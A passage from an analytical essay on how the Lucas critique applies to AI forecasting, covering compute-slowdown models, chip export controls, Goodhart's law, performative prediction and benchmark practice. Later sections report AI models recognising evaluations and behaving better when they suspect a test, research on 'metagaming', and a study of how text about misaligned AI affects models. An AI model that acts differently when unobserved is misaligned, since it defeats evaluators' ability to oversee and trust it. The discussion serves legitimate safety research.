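A forecaster who won't extend a trend needs another prediction, and predictions that a trend is about to flatten have sometimes been embarrassingly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives three examples. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* did the same for growth in solar power. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted a flattening curve to METR's data, and the next model released did better than the curve predicted.

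The essay recommends assuming that a trend nobody understands will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If AI's rapid progress began in 2019, it had lasted seven years when the essay was written, and the chance that it would end within two more years was 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The essay notes some uncertainty about what the distribution behind this formula means for AI.

These are selected failures, and the same essay shows the airspeed record stuck at about 3,500 km/h. Still, adjusting a forecast for a suspected change is hard. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after a new model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities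 (again)*. The November figure of 27 hours, measured on different tasks, was close to her January guess.

A correct extrapolation of one quantity can also mislead when readers use it to estimate another. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80%-success time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with the tasks AI completed inside two companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than test tasks, and this gap would exist even if every trend continued.

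Extrapolating AI trends is easiest to defend for the next year or so with policy unchanged, much as Lucas accepted the macroeconomic models of his day for short-term forecasts. Extrapolation can't predict the effects of a proposed policy that would change the conditions that produced the trend.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

A policy-conditional forecast is a prediction of what would happen if a government or company adopted a given policy. This can mean either the outcomes to expect in worlds where the policy is adopted or the outcomes that adopting it would cause.

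Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without a cap on compute, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if progress is fast and 2% if it is slow, and a cap halves both. Governments adopt the cap with 80% probability if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. Progress is therefore fast in most worlds with a cap, and the average risk in them is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. In worlds without a cap, it is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. A forecaster who reported both averages correctly would make the cap look harmful, although adopting it whether progress is fast or slow would cut the overall risk from 11% to 5.5%.

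The same problem arose with Haavelmo's banks, which raised interest rates when prices were already rising. Lucas's problem is separate and would remain even if governments chose policies by lottery. The forecaster would still have to know that the cap halves the risk, and may have learned this from a period when developers faced no cap.

### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a rare explicit model of how AI progress would respond if compute grew more slowly. It has two equations:

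Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and E is the compute used for experiments. A measures algorithmic efficiency, so doubling it has the same effect as doubling training compute. In the second equation, experiments improve algorithms, and a positive β makes each further improvement harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate is steady only when the top and bottom grow equally fast, so A settles into growing λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

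growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g

where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective training compute. If γ is constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues infer a constant γ because compute and the time horizon both grew exponentially up to 2025. But any two series that grow at constant rates have proportional growth rates, even if neither affects the other. Compute growth had not slowed during those years, so the data can't show that the time horizon would slow with it. Lucas raised the same problem about data from a single regime. The claim that slower compute growth would slow the time horizon therefore has to rest on the model's equations.

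They therefore ran a separate test on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same but training compute differs. After allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, one shared slope relating the logarithms of compute and time horizon explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard this as decisive, because the line flattens somewhat at the top. They also inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. The test bears only on the first equation and doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if researchers had less compute for experiments, which matters just as much for a policy forecast.

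The projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, a model that completes one-month tasks half the time is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

Both dates now look late. If a working month is about 167 hours, the longest horizon would grow from 27 hours to a month in about ten months at the November 2026 pace. The model's estimate of the effect of slower compute growth could still be right, but only if several things stay the same.

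### What would have to stay the same

The model makes experimental compute the only input to algorithmic progress. This excludes a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers in an appendix, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of human researchers grows slowly. AI labour could grow much faster, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that it already does. If progress at Anthropic doubled without faster growth in training compute, the proportionality has failed, unless experimental compute accelerated or reinforcement learning changed the return to compute.

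That return, γ, also has to stay constant. When Whitfill and colleagues let it decline with scale, as the flattening in their test suggests it may, the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

A government could also freeze the size of training runs but leave experiments alone, a case the model's simplest form does not cover. With λ/β at about 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that the paper cites, this would cut horizon growth by about half, whereas freezing all compute would eventually stop it. Companies would also have a reason to move the compute they could no longer use for training into experiments. That would be a Lucas-type response, because the policy would have changed the decision that kept the two kinds of compute in proportion.

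Finally, in the first equation, an algorithmic improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews evidence against this. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute than its predecessor to reach the same performance at 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times less at 10¹⁷. When measured with compute growing as it actually did, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

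This matters for proposed limits on AI development. One draft treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. It also recommends restricting research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall depended on growing compute, it would slow under the cap, and the cap would work better than the draft assumes. A plan that let compute grow while holding back algorithms would work less well than expected, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is thus a reduced-form relationship, which a cap could change even if no researcher behaved differently. However, the evidence covers only how well models predict text, and Forethought found no comparable measurements for reinforcement learning.

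### Chip export controls

American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to compute. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, until tighter rules ended those sales a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, and many commentators concluded that the controls had led Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently.

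Some of DeepSeek's engineering was a response to the restriction. The 2025 paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* explains that DeepSeek avoided splitting single calculations across several chips during training because the H800's slower links made this inefficient. Such workarounds recover some of the efficiency lost to a worse chip, but they don't show that DeepSeek got more out of each unit of compute than it would have with no controls.

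Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly on the existing trend, since the cost of a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year. He supports the chip export controls and his company competes with DeepSeek, but he was right to ask what would have happened without the controls. American companies also pay for compute and try to save it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money. This suggests that the bans did constrain DeepSeek, but it doesn't show how much they increased its efficiency.

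A proper test would compare the growth in Chinese developers' efficiency after 2022 with that of similar developers who could buy any chip. This comparison is hard because Chinese developers were catching up and could copy published methods, some had stockpiled chips, and smuggling makes their true compute uncertain. Limited access to chips could also slow efficiency gains, because algorithms that pay off only at scale are harder to discover without large experiments.

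Even if controls do push developers to become more efficient, the gain might offset only part of the policy's effect. If controls cut a developer's compute to a quarter of what it would have had, and the developer becomes 1.5 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, its effective compute is about 38% of what it would have been without controls. A forecaster who ignored the response would have predicted 25%. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could apply them to their larger stocks of chips, and the gain in Chinese efficiency did not necessarily narrow the gap between the two countries.

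## When measuring or predicting something changes it

Governments impose chip export controls to change what developers do. Benchmarks and published forecasts can also change behaviour, even when they are meant only to describe it. Several writers described versions of this effect in Lucas's time and later, and people often treat their ideas as interchangeable with his.

### Five related ideas

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, where the fitted relation between money, incomes and interest rates had recently broken down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". At about the same time as Goodhart, the psychologist Donald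 Campbell argued that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt both the indicator and the activity it tracks, with school test scores as one of his examples.

The investor George Soros used "reflexivity" for a feedback loop in financial markets. When optimistic investors push up a company's share price, the company can raise money more cheaply, which improves its prospects. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie used "performativity" for economic models that alter the markets they describe. After options traders adopted the Black–Scholes pricing formula in the 1970s, option prices moved closer to the formula's values, then moved away again after the 1987 crash.

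| Idea | What triggers the change | Who adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas critique | A new policy rule | People whose expectations depend on the rule |
| Goodhart's law | Someone uses a measure or regularity for control | Usually the people under control, though selection alone can be enough |
| Campbell's law | Officials base decisions on a social indicator | People and institutions that the officials judge |
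| Soros's reflexivity | Investors act on their beliefs about a market | Other investors, lenders and the companies themselves |
| MacKenzie's performativity | People put an economic model to practical use | The model's users, and through them the market |

Lucas's Phillips curve example also fits Goodhart's law, because the trade-off disappears when a government tries to exploit it. But some cases fit only one of the two ideas. For example, a company might train 100 versions of a model and release the one with the highest benchmark score. If half of the variation in scores is luck, the winner's lead over the average version will shrink by roughly half on a fresh test. Goodhart's law applies here but the Lucas critique doesn't, because the benchmark didn't change any of the 100 versions.

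Suppose a government makes a temporary tax cut permanent to keep an election promise. Households will spend more of the money, so the old relation between income and spending will no longer hold, as Lucas argued. Goodhart's law doesn't apply here, because nobody was using that relation to control anything.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the mathematics for machine learning. Their first example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. (In Lucas's notation, θ described people's behaviour. Here it describes the predictor.)

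A model is stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use produces. The stable and optimal models can be different.

Suppose a model consists of a single number, its forecast θ, and the outcome averages 10 + 0.5θ. A forecaster who starts at zero sees outcomes averaging 10 and retrains the model to forecast 10. Outcomes then average 15, so the next forecast is 15, then 17.5, and so on towards 20. At 20 the forecast is right on average, so retraining no longer changes it.

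Now suppose that the variance of the outcome also rises by 1 for each unit of θ, from a starting value v. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the average miss:

expected squared error = v + θ + (10 − 0.5θ)²

The total error is lowest at θ = 18, where outcomes average 19. The forecast is then too low by 1, but the variance is 2 lower than at the stable forecast of 20, so the total error falls from v + 20 to v + 19. Retraining won't find this improvement, because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

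Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The loss function, which scores the errors, must curve upwards by at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope can change as the model or the data change. The data must therefore respond weakly to the model compared with how sharply the loss rises away from the best fit. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the example with constant variance, ε is 0.5. If outcomes averaged 10 + 1.2θ instead, ε would be 1.2, and the forecasts would run 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing.

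*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when the data respond more strongly to the model, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, covers a related result that retraining a generative model on data that include its own output converges if the generated share of the data is small enough.

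The deployed model plays much the same role here as the policy rule in Lucas's argument. But Perdomo and colleagues assume that the map D stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. That assumption could fail in the way Lucas described. Loan applicants who learned that the bank retrains every year might start preparing for next year's model, and the bank's earlier estimate of how they respond would then be out of date.

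### Developers who train for the benchmark

Scores can become misleading without anyone cheating. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt distinguished training on a benchmark's actual questions from legitimate training on the kind of task it contains. They compared more than fifty open language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For a given amount of training compute, models from after November 2023 scored clearly higher than older ones. When they gave every model the same extra training on relevant practice material and tested again, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

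Much of the apparent gain in efficiency on these two tests therefore probably came from practice. A forecaster who extrapolated the raw scores would have mistaken better preparation for better general methods. Practice still gives a model real skill at what it practised, in this case school maths, and the scores mislead only if people take them as evidence of something broader.

*Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, studies this coverage problem as a game. An evaluator cares about every task that matters to society but knows only some of them. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and then a developer builds a model. If the tasks are fixed and public, the developer has no reason to improve the model on any others. The paper proves that a fixed public list cannot guarantee the best outcome for society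 if it leaves out any relevant task.

If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer does best by preparing for each possible task in proportion to how likely it seems. The loss to society is then at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the true importance of each task, where B is the largest possible difference between two models on a single task. A private test can therefore lead a developer to work on skills the evaluator has never thought of, but only if the developer believes they might be tested.

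Repeated testing reveals what the evaluator tends to ask. If there are N relevant tasks and the evaluator reveals k per round for t rounds, the limit on the loss becomes

4B × kt/(kt + N).

With 400 tasks and 16 revealed each round, the fraction reaches one half after 25 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. In simulations based on results from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected the gaps in its tests, but peaked and then fell if it did. Correction may be slow in practice. Truong and colleagues report that the benchmark collection HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

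This analysis is close to Lucas's argument, with the scoring rule as the policy and the developer's beliefs about the test as the expectations. But it contains no data on how real developers respond, so it shows the direction of the incentives but not how much they matter.

Developers can also raise a score without changing the model. Fortune (2026) describes a known industry practice of re-running evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores, and reports that some experts wondered whether OpenAI had done this with its model GPT-6 Astra. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI's documentation for one internal test didn't give the number of questions. Choosing the best of several runs is like choosing the best of 100 models, so it fits Goodhart's law better than the Lucas critique.

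### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs but in only 10% of real tasks, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.9%, while the rate in real use will be 9.1%. The gap equals the difference in how often the model suspects a test (80 percentage points) times the difference that suspicion makes to its misbehaviour rate (9 points), so the test is accurate if either difference is zero.

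Developers have reported mostly on how often models suspect a test. Anthropic withheld full results on whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime, explaining that the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the scenarios were all variants of three basic stories, Anthropic expected that the model recognized them even when it didn't say so. It therefore didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

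In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. The finding doesn't establish this, because more signs could mean that the model recognizes more tests or only that it mentions them more often. OpenAI researchers also study what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight from outside the scenario it has been given. Metagaming can be easier to measure than evaluation awareness because researchers don't have to establish whether the model believes it is in a test.

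A model that recognizes tests resembles the firms in Lucas's tax example, which bought more equipment when they thought the credit was temporary. Evaluators use results from tests, where the model usually expects a grader, to predict its behaviour in situations where it usually doesn't. More tests of the same kind won't show how its behaviour differs between the two.

However, the analogy is incomplete. Lucas could calculate how firms would respond because he assumed that they maximize profit. An AI model may behave better in tests merely because its training linked test-like situations with careful behaviour, and no theory yet predicts how large that effect will be.

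Evaluators can also make the two regimes more alike, which is rarely possible for an economist studying a policy nobody has tried. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. A high-stakes task may look like a test wherever a model meets it. If the same tasks occur equally often in testing and in real use, the model will suspect a test about as often in both, and the results will still be representative. In the numerical example, a model that suspected a test 90% of the time everywhere would misbehave in 1.9% of tasks everywhere. But developers want to test many dangerous situations that models don't yet meet in real use, and evaluators can't match those tests to real use.

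Unlike economists studying households, AI researchers can directly alter a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misaligned behaviour increased in some tests.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, asked whether a public forecast can be correct if people react to it. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses a quarter of a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50%. Publishing a forecast of 60% would reduce the candidate's vote to 57.5%, making the forecast wrong. A forecast of 58% would be correct, because it would reduce the vote by two points.

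A forecast that is still correct after people react to it always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. On a graph of the actual result against the published forecast, both from 0 to 100%, the curve starts on or above the diagonal line where the two are equal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. Finding that point is harder, because the forecaster has to know how people will react. There may also be several such points, and then the forecaster's choice among them helps determine the outcome.

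Policies with thresholds break the continuity condition. Suppose an AI project has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the government will stop it if the published risk is 10% or more, and stopping it cuts the risk to 1%. No single published number can be correct, because the true risk is 1% if forecasters publish 10% or more and 20% if they publish anything lower. They can avoid the problem by publishing two policy-conditional forecasts, 20% if the project continues and 1% if the government stops it. Both can be right whatever the government does.

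Muth noted in 1961 that under rational expectations, a public forecast would have no substantial effect unless it contained inside information. Otherwise, people would already expect what it predicted. Lucas used the same assumption to calculate how people respond to policy, and it leaves little room for forecasts that change behaviour. To change behaviour, a forecast must tell people something new or help them coordinate.

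The chip industry used Moore's law in the second way. From the 1990s, industry groups published roadmaps of the advances each new generation of chips would need to keep up the pace, so that chipmakers and their suppliers could plan for the same dates. Gordon Moore, who made the original prediction in 1965, came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. This supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that expectations helped keep the trend smooth. But a shared target wasn't always enough. In the early 2000s the roadmaps also projected clock speeds above 10 gigahertz within about a decade, and heat kept ordinary processors far below that.

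Forecasts about AI can affect their subject more directly, because developers train models on text that includes those forecasts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about misaligned AI makes models less aligned. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

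They then asked each version 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, the model has to say whether it would make its successor loyal to the developers' specification or to its own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to test whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

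| Training text | Misaligned answers, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned answers, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on more documents about misaligned AI had only a small effect, which didn't carry over to the held-back questions. The effect also reversed after further training to make the models helpful and safe. The model trained on more of these documents then gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues did find other ways of adding such documents that led to a lasting increase in misaligned answers.

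The filtered version is better evidence that existing writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed 9.3% of the original training text, including neutral discussion of AI, so the result doesn't show that warnings about misalignment in particular cause the harm. Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which persisted after the further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on these documents gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. All these figures come from a small model choosing between two written answers, which is weak evidence of what a larger model would do when given real tasks.
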